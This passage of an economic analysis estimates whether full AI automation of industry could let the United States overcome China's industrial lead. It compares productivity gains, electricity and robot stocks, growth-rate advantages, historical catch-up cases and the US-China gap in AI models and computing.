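- More productive workers: about 2×. By one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, better than 99.9% of colleagues, would produce 1.6 times as much as the average worker. By another, the figure is 1.9.
- Better-run firms: about 3×. Research on differences between firms implies that one two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as average. Davidson and Hadshar do not go further up the scale, because AI could not quickly improve a firm's physical equipment.
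- More manual workers: about 2×, as people whose office work AI has taken over move into manual jobs.

Forethought's summary of the paper adds that the tenfold increase could come within a few years.

The three factors probably overlap. Firms with excellent workers are more productive partly because of those workers, so multiplying the gain from better workers by the gain from better firms counts some of the improvement twice.

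A larger problem is that factories have no more machines than before, even if twice as many workers, each twice as productive, supply four times as much labour. Suppose, for illustration, that wages and capital each account for half of costs. Quadrupling labour then doubles output if labour can replace machines fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1), but raises it by only 60% if labour is a poor replacement (σ = 0.5). Better organisation multiplies the result because it makes both machines and people more productive. The table compares Davidson and Hadshar's threefold gain from organisation with a more cautious 1.5-fold gain, chosen for illustration.

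| Gain from better organisation | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6-fold (2.6 doublings) | 4.8-fold (2.3 doublings) |
| 1.5× | 3-fold (1.6 doublings) | 2.4-fold (1.3 doublings) |

Today's large US power plants could not meet a tenfold rise in industry's demand for electricity. American industry bought 1,042 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about a quarter of all sales, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. If industry needed ten times as much and everyone else used the same as now, the country would need about 13,400 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Its large power plants could generate only about 11,200 billion even if they all ran at full power every hour of the year, which solar and wind farms can't do.

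AI might reduce the power needed per product, but probably not enough to avoid building many new power stations. By Binder's estimates, even a fully automated economy would need at least 2.4 years to double its energy production. A tenfold rise in industrial output within a few years, using mostly human labour, is therefore hard to believe. A threefold rise is far more plausible because it would require about 50% more electricity than the country uses today.

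AI direction multiplies the output of the workers and factories a country already has. If it triples output everywhere, a country with three units of output reaches nine and a rival with one unit reaches three, so the ratio between them stays the same whatever the size of the gain. AI cannot direct machinists a country does not have or reorganise a supply chain that is mostly abroad, and new machinists still need machines. Idle plant makes the gain easier to achieve. The National Bureau of Statistics of China reports that large industrial firms used 74.4% of their capacity in 2025, so running everything at full capacity would raise their output by about a third, or 0.4 doublings. Crude steel production fell by 4.4% that year to 961 million tonnes, and cement production fell by 6.9%. Both industries could presumably produce more without new plants. American factories also have spare capacity,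 so using idle plant would widen China's lead only if China had more of it.

If the smaller country instead used AI direction first, a threefold gain would let it match the larger country's output, but only until the larger country adopted the same methods. The larger country's output would then return to three times the smaller's, because the improvement happens only once. To keep an advantage, the smaller country would have to turn its extra output into power plants, machine tools and robots before the larger country caught up. In the seed model, tripling the old economy's contribution brings the automated sector forward by at most 1.8 years.

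Existing factories would keep much of their value when robots arrived. Forethought expects many of the first robots to be humanoid, because most existing equipment is designed for human operators. People could also keep running the old machines while robots used the new ones. Over time, equipment designed for robots would be much more efficient, and the advantage of owning older equipment would fade.

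### China's lead by type of stock

The size of China's lead over the United States depends heavily on the measure used. The robot figures in the table come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives installations for 2025. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) gives the number at work in China in 2024, and Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025) reports IFR's figure for the United States. The electricity figures come from the two governments' statistics, and the American figures include small solar systems.

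| Type of stock or yearly output | China | United States | Ratio | Doublings | Value if everything doubled yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, 2025 | 10,575 billion kWh | 4,522 billion kWh | 2.3 | 1.2 | 15 months |
| Generating capacity, end of 2025 | 3,891 GW | 1,340 GW | 2.9 | 1.5 | 18 months |
| Industrial robots in use, 2024 | 2,027,000 | 393,700 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 28 months |
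| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 38 months |

The ratio of Chinese to American robots is higher for new installations than for robots in use, so China's lead in robots in use is still growing. In 2025, installations rose by 20% in China and by 12% in the United States.

However, a country can install robots without being able to make them. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed in China in 2025, and foreign firms supplied the rest. According to official Chinese statistics, China produced 773,000 industrial robots that year, more than the roughly 600,000 that IFR counts as installed worldwide, so the two sources must define an industrial robot differently. IFR's installation figures are safer for comparing countries because one organisation compiles them all.

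The last column of the table assumes that all types of stock double at the same speed, which will not be true in the first few years. If American robot production doubled every six months, it would reach China's present rate of installation in 19 months. In Binder's model, the United States would need about 2.7 years to match China's current electricity generation if plants ran round the clock, and about 4.7 years at present operating hours, before allowing for construction delays. China's lead in electricity is the smallest in the table but would probably take the longest to match. Its lead in robots is very large, but a country with enough power, metal and machine tools could make up for it fairly quickly.

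Generating capacity gives a less reliable comparison than electricity generated, because a solar farm produces much less electricity in a year than a nuclear plant of the same rated power. But it shows how quickly China can already build power plants. Using human workers, China increased its capacity by 16.1% in 2025, a pace that would double it every 4.6 years. It added about 540 gigawatts, equal to 40% of all American capacity, although four-fifths of the addition was wind and solar. Chinese factories also made 371 gigawatts of power generation equipment that year, over a third more than the year before. Industrial stock like these factories would speed up the slowest part of the changeover.

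China's electricity generation grew by 4.8% in 2025, while American electricity sales rose by about 2%. If both countries kept these rates, China would be generating three times as much electricity as the United States in just under ten years. China's lead in electricity is therefore likely to be larger the later full automation arrives.

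## Why would one country's industry grow faster than another's?

Even if every country could use the same machines and equally capable AI, industry could grow faster in some countries than in others, because countries differ in how much they reinvest, where they get their energy, how many hours their plants run and how quickly they build. Without such differences, industry would grow at about the same rate everywhere, and a threefold lead would last. Several of these differences are large enough to close a threefold gap within five years, but few are likely to last that long, because a country losing its lead can usually copy what its rival is doing.

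### What each advantage is worth

If both countries start at the same time, the years needed to close a threefold gap equal 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) divided by the difference between their growth rates. The rates in the table come from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, in which Binder changes one condition at a time in a model of an automated American economy. The smaller country has the advantage in every row.

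| Smaller country | Larger country | Growth rates per year | Years to close the gap | Larger country's expansion by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvests everything | Reinvests half | 0.80 and 0.40 | 2.7 | 3-fold |
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | Solar panels and batteries | 0.79 and 0.45 | 3.2 | 4-fold |
| Plants run as in wartime | Plants run at present hours | 0.79 and 0.56 | 4.8 | 15-fold |
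| Average building delay of 3 months | Average building delay of 2 years | 0.70 and 0.48 | 5.0 | 11-fold |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas extraction needing five times the capital | Solar panels and batteries | 0.58 and 0.45 | 8.5 | 45-fold |
| Average building delay of 3 months | Average building delay of 1 year | 0.70 and 0.59 | 10 | 360-fold |
| Nuclear power | Solar panels and batteries | 0.50 and 0.45 | 22 | 20,000-fold |

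If the larger country had the advantage instead, its lead would grow from threefold to ninefold in the same number of years. Some advantages, such as using nuclear rather than solar power, are too small to matter. Energy probably limits industry on Earth to roughly a 1,000-fold expansion, so a country with nuclear power would reach that limit long before it caught up with a solar-powered rival three times its size.

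### Reinvestment

Reinvestment makes the largest difference in the table, but the comparison is extreme, since nobody can reinvest everything while people need to eat. Economists often describe the choice between consuming now and investing for later with the Ramsey model. Let G be the fastest growth rate the economy could reach. Let p be the discount rate, which measures how much less people value consumption for each year they have to wait. Let η (eta) measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The growth rate that people would choose is

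g = (G − p) / η

Suppose G is 0.8 and people are very patient, so p is close to zero. If η is 1, they choose to grow at 0.8 and reinvest nearly everything. If η is 2, they choose to grow at 0.4 and reinvest half. Binder reports that estimates of η run from about 1 to 2, so they are consistent with reinvesting anywhere from half to nearly everything. Binder also reports a survey of more than 200 economists in which the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35.

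However, this range reflects disagreement about how people in general value consumption, so it is not evidence that one nation is twice as willing to wait as another. If η were 1 in the smaller country and 1.35 in the larger, closing a threefold gap would take 5.3 years instead of 2.7.

The discount rate also depends on how safe investments are. If investors expect a 10% chance each year that they will lose their factories to war or confiscation, p rises by about 0.1. If η is 1, growth falls from 0.8 to 0.7, and an equally patient but safer country could close a threefold gap in 11 years. Political stability might therefore matter about as much as fast construction.

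A higher rate of reinvestment would also take time to speed up growth. A country that reinvested 90% would not grow faster than one that reinvested 70% until both had built up their machinery and metals industries, because at first industry makes too few capital goods for the extra money to buy.

### Energy

A country that burned fossil fuels while its rival depended on solar panels and four-hour batteries could close a threefold gap in 3.2 years, if it could find enough fuel. Its industry would grow 13-fold in that time. Building the world's existing capital took about 500 billion barrels of oil. If new capital took as much oil to build, a country that began with an eighth of the world's industry (roughly the American share of manufacturing) would use about 740 billion barrels, almost half as much as the world has ever extracted.

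Gas and coal could replace some of the oil, but extraction costs would rise long before the smaller country caught up. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, the fossil-fuelled economy would grow at only 0.58 a year and would need 8.5 years to close the gap. It would eventually have to switch to electricity from other sources, and the difference between nuclear and solar power is small, so fossil fuel would give it only a temporary advantage in growth.

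Countries with a lot of cheap energy could still attract industry from elsewhere. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell points out that American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the region's oil, not its workers. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and Trammell expects that share to stay low for a long time.

### Plant hours

A country with a third of its rival's industry would catch up in 4.8 years if it ran its plants at wartime hours while the rival kept to present hours. If it ran them every hour of the week and the rival ran at wartime hours, it would catch up in 2.3 years (growth rates of 1.26 and 0.79 per year, respectively).

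An advantage from running factories for longer hours would be difficult to keep. Most factories stop at night or at weekends to suit their workers, so once robots do the work, every country has the same reason to keep its machines running. Hours could still differ because of noise and traffic rules, maintenance, and the supply of electricity after dark, which could be a problem for a country that depends on solar panels and batteries that run out overnight. Longer hours are more likely to matter during the changeover, while factories still need people. A country that can staff night shifts would then get through the slow first doubling sooner.

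### Construction and permits

If a factory takes two years to build, its materials wait only one year on average before they are used in production, because they arrive gradually. If the finished plant then has to wait another year for a grid connection or a final inspection, all of its capital sits idle for that year, and the average delay doubles to two years. A year-long wait for a permit before the builder buys anything slows growth much less, provided that firms can apply early for plants they will need later.

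Denain and Rivière's construction times for robot plants imply average delays of about four months in China and at least one year in most Western countries. Interpolating in Binder's table of construction delays gives growth rates of about 0.69 for China and 0.59 for the West. If these differences lasted, China's threefold lead over the United States would grow to almost fivefold in five years. If American plants also waited a year for a grid connection, the American growth rate would fall to 0.48, and China's lead would grow to more than eightfold in the same period.

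These figures assume that Western construction would stay slow even in an economy where a year's delay means missing almost one doubling. Tesla's Shanghai factory, built in 168 days, shows that an American company can build quickly where the authorities allow it. The obstacle is therefore partly political, and a government could remove it if the consequences of falling behind became serious enough.

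### Differences between national economies

Binder also calculated the maximum growth rate for 18 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies. The calculation assumes free labour and uses 2018 tables that divide each economy into 45 industries.

| Country | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.39 | 1.8 years |
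| Italy | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Japan | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| United States | 0.54 | 1.3 years |
| Netherlands | 0.64 | 1.1 years |
| France | 0.68 | 1.0 years |

Germany has the lowest rate of all 18 countries. France has the highest once Binder leaves out Britain (0.92) and Ireland (1.14), whose figures are unreliable. The average of the remaining 16 is 0.54.

If these rates were right, France could close a threefold gap with Germany in 3.8 years. That is hard to believe, because the two neighbours use similar machines and Germany is known for making them. Much of the spread in growth rates probably comes from problems in the data. Multinational companies book profits in Ireland, which makes Irish output look large compared with the country's factories. Britain's capital stock figures seem to be faulty. Statisticians in every country estimate capital by adding up past investment and assuming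 how long buildings and machines last, so different assumptions can produce different growth rates from similar factories.

Using the coarser table also lowers the estimated American growth rate by 0.07 per year. If two countries' growth rates really differed by that much, the faster-growing one could start with a third of the other's industrial stock and catch up in 16 years.

Even if the differences in these rates are accurate, they might not last. The rates describe the production methods each country used in 2018, given its wages, energy prices and mix of industries. If French methods let industry reproduce itself faster, an automated German economy could adopt them. The list also leaves out China, because it isn't an OECD member, so we can't use it to tell whether Chinese or American industry would reproduce itself faster.

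### Would authoritarian states grow faster?

Some researchers expect politics to cause the largest differences. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an AI boom is more likely to involve China and the Gulf states if it depends on automating chip factories and the industry behind them than if it depends on software alone, because these countries have strong industry and permissive regulation. In Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion.

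An authoritarian government could hold down consumption without losing an election and build a power station despite objections from local residents. Suppose it made its country reinvest 80% of output while a democracy reinvested 50%. If industry grew at a rate of 0.8 per year when all output was reinvested, the two countries would grow at 0.64 and 0.40, and the authoritarian country could close a threefold gap in 4.6 years. If it instead began with three times as much industry as the democracy, it would have nine times as much by then.

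The growth record of authoritarian states is weak evidence that autocracy speeds growth. The economist Max Roser argues that China and other autocracies grew quickly because they started poor and were catching up, not because they were autocracies. Poor countries can adopt existing methods, while rich countries, most of which are democracies, have to wait for new technology. A simple comparison therefore makes autocracy look better for growth than it is. Growth also varies widely among autocracies, from China's long boom to Venezuela's collapse.

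Central planning might also waste some of what it reinvests. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argues that prices help calculate the best use of resources, which a very capable AI could probably do without them, but also reveal what people want and what they would give up to get it, which an AI might be unable to work out from outside. This objection is strongest for consumer goods. An economy that reinvests most of its output mainly needs steel, power and machines, and engineers can calculate those needs much more easily. The objection would matter more as consumption grew.

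Investors may also distrust a government that can seize their factories. That distrust raises the discount rate and lowers investment, unless the state does most of the investing itself. A regime that fears unrest might slow automation to avoid angering displaced workers, or it might suppress their protests and automate faster than a democracy could.

Permissive regulation is a stronger explanation for faster growth than authoritarian rule is. Building quickly and running plants at night raise the growth rate under any form of government, and democracies have suspended many of their usual rules in wartime.

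### Competition narrows the differences

The Ramsey model describes an isolated country that can choose how much to consume without worrying about anyone else. In practice, as Binder points out, firms compete for market share, countries for power and individuals for position. This competition pushes every country to reinvest more, and the differences between their reinvestment rates shrink as they all approach the maximum.

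| Smaller country reinvests | Larger country reinvests | Difference in growth rates | Years to close a threefold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.24 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 80% | 0.12 | 9.2 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.08 | 14 |

The timing of the larger country's response also matters. Suppose the smaller country reinvests everything and the larger one reinvests half. After 21 months, the larger country's lead has fallen from threefold to 1.5-fold. If it then begins to reinvest everything too, the ratio stays at 1.5. The smaller country overtakes only if the larger one keeps reinvesting just half for almost three years.

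The larger country might reinvest less than the smaller one if it misread the data or if its voters refused to consume less. Competition is also weaker inside an alliance, so members might be content to let one of them grow fastest. But between the United States and China, a large difference in reinvestment would probably not last long enough to close a threefold gap by itself.

Smaller advantages can still add up. Suppose one country reinvests 80% of its output and its buildings are delayed by three months on average, while another reinvests 70% and its buildings are delayed by a year. Their growth rates are about 0.56 and 0.41 per year. If the faster-growing country starts with a third as much industry, it catches up in seven and a half years. By then the other country's industry has doubled four and a half times, well within the roughly ten doublings possible on Earth.

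### Investment from abroad

Countries can fund industrial growth with foreign investment as well as their own savings. A country with cheap energy and fast permits might attract investors from places with neither. Trammell expects automation to make this easier, because robot factories don't need skilled workers nearby and could operate in almost any territory.

High returns would also let investors shift capital between countries faster. Trammell calculates that an investor who starts with equal amounts of capital in two countries, and puts all new investment into one, would have twice as much there as in the other after about a decade if capital earns 5% a year, and within a year if it earns 100%.

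Even a small flow could change which country is ahead. Suppose two countries would both grow at 0.8 a year, but investors in the larger one send a tenth of their new capital to the smaller one. The larger country then grows at 0.72. Its share of the combined industrial stock falls by 8% a year, from three-quarters to half in about five years:

ln(0.75 / 0.5) / 0.08 = 5.1 years

The smaller country would catch up even though its people saved no more than their rivals. Foreign investors would still own the factories they had built there, but the host government could tax or regulate the factories, or seize them in a war.

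Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, reach a similar result over a much longer period. In their model, capital flows to the country with the better technology, which they assume will be the United States throughout this century. With transformative AI and the demographic conditions of 2024, the United States produces 25.3% of world output in 2100 and China 16.9%. China's larger industrial base doesn't keep it ahead in this model, because investors can build elsewhere.

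Foreign investment can speed up a country's industrial growth only if other governments allow money and machines to leave. A government that expected industrial strength to decide a conflict would have good reason to stop its investors from building a rival's factories. Free movement of capital is more plausible between allies, so the United States might gain more from European or Japanese investment than from Chinese investment.

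### When the United States overtook Britain

Britain and the United States provide a historical check on the catch-up formula. A table in Macmillan's textbook *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* puts Britain's share of world manufacturing output in 1860 at 19.9% and the United States' share at 7.2%, a ratio of 2.8. By 1880 the shares were 22.9% and 14.7%, and by 1900 they were 18.5% and 23.6%. If the ratio changed at a steady rate between 1880 and 1900, the two countries drew level in about 1893.

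The growth rates come from a separate study, *The Spread of Manufacturing to the Periphery 1870-2007* (Bénétrix, O'Rourke and Williamson, 2012), which fitted trends to the logarithm of each country's manufacturing output. The rates are therefore continuous and can be used in the formula directly. American output grew by 4.8% a year from 1870 to 1889 and by 4.5% a year from 1890 to 1913. British output grew by 1.8% and 1.9% a year in the same periods. An index of British industrial production published by Fordham University also implies growth of about 1.8% a year in both periods.

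Britain's 2.8-fold lead has a natural logarithm of 1.02. If the difference of three percentage points also held in the 1860s, the United States had closed 0.90 of that 1.02 by 1890. The remaining 0.12 took another four and a half years at the later difference of 2.6 points. The formula predicts that the United States would overtake Britain in 1894, about a year after it seems to have done so.

This tests only whether the two sets of estimates agree. Historians calculated the growth rates afterwards, and a forecaster in 1860 would have had to guess them to predict the date. Still, it shows that an ordinary difference in growth rates can erase an almost threefold industrial lead in about 33 years. Britain lost its lead even though its own output roughly doubled in that time.

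### When China overtook the United States

The same calculation overestimates how long China took to catch up if we use dollar figures for the starting ratio. In 2000, American manufacturers produced roughly four times as much value added as Chinese ones at market exchange rates. Bénétrix and colleagues find that manufacturing grew by 9.8% a year in China and 4.2% in the United States from 1990 to 2007. At that difference of 5.6 percentage points, closing a fourfold gap should have taken about 25 years, but China drew level around 2010.

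| | United States and Britain | China and United States |
|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1860 | 2000 |
| Leader's initial advantage | 2.8-fold | about 4-fold |
| Follower's growth per year | 4.8%, then 4.5% | 9.8% |
| Leader's growth per year | 1.8%, then 1.9% | 4.2% |
| Predicted date of overtaking | 1894 | 2025 |
| Actual date | about 1893 | about 2010 |

To close a fourfold gap in ten years, China's industry would have needed to grow almost 14 points a year faster than American industry. The measured difference in growth rates accounts for about two-fifths of this, so the rest must come from other changes. China's currency rose against the dollar and Chinese prices rose, and both raised the dollar value of the same goods. The growth rates are also averages for 1990 to 2007, so they leave out the recession that hit American factories in 2008 and 2009.

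The formula works only if the starting ratio and the growth rates measure the same thing. The growth rates measure quantities of goods, while the dollar ratio also depends on prices. Suppose Chinese goods cost half as much as similar American ones in 2000. America would then have produced twice the quantity of goods that China did, and at the same growth rates China would have caught up by 2012. For automated industry, too, comparing numbers of machines or power stations would give a better forecast than comparing dollar values.

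Growth advantages as large as China's have seldom lasted. Bénétrix and colleagues compared countries' industrial growth in one period with their growth in the next and found a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 in the 19th century but 0.3 or less in the 20th. A country that grew quickly in one period of the 20th century was only slightly more likely than others to do so in the next.

### Catching up without workers

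In both historical cases, the country that was behind grew faster partly because it had labour to add. Bénétrix and colleagues divide manufacturing output per person into three factors: output per factory worker, the share of workers who are in factories, and the share of the population that works. A country that is industrialising can raise all three, while one that has already industrialised can mainly raise output per worker. Under full automation, output would not depend on the number of factory workers, so a country could no longer gain on its rivals by moving people from farms to factories.

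In 1900, American industry produced only 69% as much per person as British industry, according to figures from the historian Paul Bairoch reproduced by Macmillan. The United States led in total industrial output because it had far more people. From these figures and the shares of world output, we estimate that faster population growth accounted for about two-fifths of the American gain on Britain between 1860 and 1900. If the two populations had grown at the same rate and output per person had followed its actual path, the United States would have caught up around 1908, some 15 years later than it did.

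The other three-fifths came from higher output per person. Some of that came from copying the new industrial technologies, which began in Britain and soon spread to North America. But copying cannot explain all of it, because by 1913 American industry produced 10% more per person than British industry.

Population growth cannot explain China's gain, since its population grew no faster than America's between 1990 and 2007. China gained by moving workers into factories and giving them better equipment and methods, many of which came from abroad. No one has separated these effects well enough to say how much of the 5.6-point difference would have remained without cheap labour. Trammell describes underused labour as the main reason poor countries have been able to grow faster than rich ones. Imported machines and know-how quickly make that labour more productive, but this opportunity for faster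 growth disappears when machines no longer need workers. Countries' relative incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with.

An automated country could still catch up by copying better machines, at a speed that depends on how quickly technology spreads. But copying would stop helping once its machines were as good as its rival's. To overtake a country with three times as much industry, it would have to reinvest more, build faster or attract more capital for years without its rival responding.

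## How much earlier could one country start than another?

American AI models are roughly four to eleven months ahead of Chinese ones, depending on how the lead is measured. If industry doubled every year, the United States would need to begin automated growth 19 months before China to cancel a threefold Chinese lead in industry, so its lead in AI is too short to do this by itself. Automated growth also requires robots and factories, which China builds quickly, so China could make up some or all of the lost time. The gap between start dates could instead grow if the United States kept its best AI from other countries.

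### From better AI to automated factories

Before its industry can compound, a country needs AI that can do the full range of human work, robots that this AI can control, and the first factories in which those robots build more machines. If each country completes these steps one after another, the start gap is

d = lead in AI + time saved in developing robots + time saved in building factories

Each term is positive if the smaller country is faster and negative if the larger one is. The table shows how the later steps can cancel an AI lead. It assumes that American AI is ready seven months before Chinese AI and, for illustration, that both countries then need a year to develop working robots. The building times for robot plants come from Denain and Rivière: about eight months in China, two years for a new plant in most Western countries, and about eight months if an American firm converts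 a car plant.

| Months after American AI is ready | United States, new plant | United States, converted car plant | China, new plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ready | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Robots ready | 12 | 12 | 19 |
| First automated factory ready | 36 | 20 | 27 |

If American firms build new plants at the usual Western speed, China starts nine months earlier despite its worse AI. With yearly doubling, China's threefold lead would grow to fivefold by the time the United States started. If American firms convert car plants instead, the United States keeps its seven-month head start.

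Countries can also work on several steps at once. China could build robot plants and improve its robots while its AI was still behind. Each country would then start when the last of the three requirements was ready, so an American lead in AI would not let the United States start earlier if it were still waiting for robots.

Robots may well be the last requirement. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index*, reports that robots have a success rate of only 12% on real-world tasks and that China leads the United States in robotics. China also installs about nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States, which gives its engineers many more places to test new ones. But the country with better AI could use it to design and train robots faster. A lead in AI could therefore grow during robot development if the obstacle is design, and shrink if it is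 physical testing or a shortage of parts.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure the AI gap by finding the American model that matches a new Chinese one and counting the months between their release dates. To decide which models match, they need to combine many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory. This statistical method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so success on a hard test counts for more than success on an easy one.

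The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, uses the same kind of statistics but runs the tests itself. CAISI (2026) estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI downloaded the model and tested it on its own servers in software, science, mathematics and hacking. Overall it matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, but in hacking it matched a model only four months older.

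In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a larger model that did better still. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, judged that the gap had shrunk from between six and nine months to perhaps three to five. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) used early test results to place Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index and found a similar gap.

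That analysis also distinguishes two gaps, so one number is not enough. The backward-looking gap is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese models will take to match today's best American model. To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores until it reached the estimated score of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026.

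| Source | Chinese models | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models since 2023 | Backward-looking, many benchmarks | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Backward-looking, CAISI's own tests | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Backward-looking, CAISI's own tests | about 6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Backward-looking, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
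| scaling01 | Moonshot's and Z.ai's future models | Forward-looking, each company's trend | 8.6 to 8.8 months |
| scaling01 | All Chinese companies' future models | Forward-looking, national trend | 11 months |

The start gap is the time between the day one country has good enough AI and the day the other does. The forward-looking gap is the better guide to it, but is less certain because it depends on a forecast. For the national trend, the forward-looking gap is likely about 9 to 14 months.

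Release dates can understate a country's lead, because companies use their models before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. If a company used a new model to design robots while withholding it from customers, its country's head start would begin before outsiders could measure it.

All these tests date from the summer or earlier, before OpenAI released GPT-6. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could reach nine months.

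Other reports describe the gap as almost closed. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's *AI Index* found the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October. But a small difference in scores can correspond to many months of progress, especially on tests that most models have nearly mastered. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of school competition problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When CAISI used an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 78%.

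Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because when the leader speeds up, a follower can be fewer months behind even though the difference in ability has not shrunk. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months and eight index points behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI measured a long-run pace of 14 points a year for the leading models. At that pace, eight points would take almost seven months, so American progress was probably faster than usual in this period.

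### Nine times the computing capacity

The American advantage in computing is much larger. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for Forethought, estimates that the US has about nine times China's AI computing capacity. According to Parrack, this advantage matters more than a research lead of a few months and becomes more valuable as AI improves. More computing lets a country run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and later more AI workers throughout its economy and armed forces.

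If computing capacity doubled every year, China would need 38 months to reach the present American level. It could start automated production sooner than that, because the first factories need relatively few chips. Binder estimates that a server with eight chips can replace about 130 workers, so replacing a million workers would take around 62,000 chips, which China could almost certainly spare. A shortage of chips would hold China back more by slowing the research that produces capable AI and by limiting how many machines that AI could direct once production had grown.

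The ratio between countries can also overstate any one company's advantage. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing while American companies could not. If four American companies split the American total equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much computing as a single Chinese project using all of China's.

### What the AI lead is worth

Suppose the United States started automated production before China by the full length of its AI lead, with no delays in robots or factories reducing that gap. The table shows how much of China's industrial lead would remain when China started, if industry doubled every year. The last column gives the break-even doubling time for a threefold lead.

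| Start gap | Threefold lead becomes | 1.6-fold lead becomes | United States overtakes a threefold lead if industry doubles in less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.5 months |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 1.07 | 4.4 months |
| 9 months | 1.8 | 0.95 | 5.7 months |
| 11 months | 1.6 | 0.85 | 6.9 months |
| 14 months | 1.3 | 0.71 | 8.8 months |

If China began with three times as much industry, it would stay ahead even with the longest gap that Epoch AI recorded. If its lead were only 60%, as it is by value added at market prices, a head start of about eight months for the other country would be enough to offset it.

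Faster doubling would favour the United States. Binder's estimates of the doubling time for production methods chosen to suit machines range from four to eight months. If doubling took six months, the middle of that range, an 11-month gap would overcome a threefold lead, but a seven-month gap would not. An economy built to serve consumers would take longer to double the first time, so both gaps would offset less of the lead at first.

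### Davidson's argument that production will spread

Davidson, in an essay for Forethought, expects the country with the best AI to have trouble keeping automated production to itself. AI supplies thinking, but making things also takes workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. American AI companies would therefore earn the most by selling their services wherever factories already exist.

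In Davidson's example, American AI teaches German workers to build robots in German factories. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany. For this reason, Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI arrives to take place outside the United States, even if American companies have a large lead in AI. If several American companies compete for German customers, German firms might also keep most of the profit.

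Companies abroad could also copy technology by taking apart a robot or a chip, or by training their own AI on the answers of a better one. Sometimes they can copy from an announcement alone. Davidson argues that OpenAI made models like o1 much easier to reproduce when it published a graph showing that o1 did better with more computing time per question.

The US government could ban such sales, but the ban would have to cover many companies and products, and each blocked sale would make the country poorer in the short run. Customers might also turn to Chinese AI instead. Davidson concludes that only a large, coordinated effort could stop the technology from spreading. This might happen if a small group seized power and set out to dominate the world economy. Davidson thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian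 countries.

The contest with China depends heavily on who may buy American AI. If American companies sold their best AI to Chinese manufacturers, the part of the start gap due to AI would disappear, and China would keep its larger industrial base. If they sold only to allies, China would still start later, and it would face the combined industry of the United States, Japan, Germany and others. Spreading production to allies would reduce China's industrial lead, but the United States would have to share the gains with those allies, which could tax the new factories and make their own decisions about them.

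### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves very quickly, debated the essay with Davidson in public. Kokotajlo accepts that American companies would sell products and build factories abroad, but he and Davidson disagree about whether others could learn from them in time.

Copying a product has always depended on people who hear about it, take it apart, work out how it was made and set up production. Kokotajlo argues that if AI made the leading country progress 100 times faster than normal, human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to do this, and their copy would be obsolete by the time they succeeded. Spying would become harder too, since few humans would know anything worth stealing and companies could stop their AI systems from leaking.

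Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as well. Designing a product from scratch is harder than designing it with a finished example to study, so it is not obvious why AI should speed up invention but not copying. Davidson assumed that the followers also had powerful AI, either their own or bought from American companies, while Kokotajlo assumed that for some months only one country would have AI far beyond human ability. Kokotajlo agreed that copying could be almost as fast as invention if everyone had such AI.

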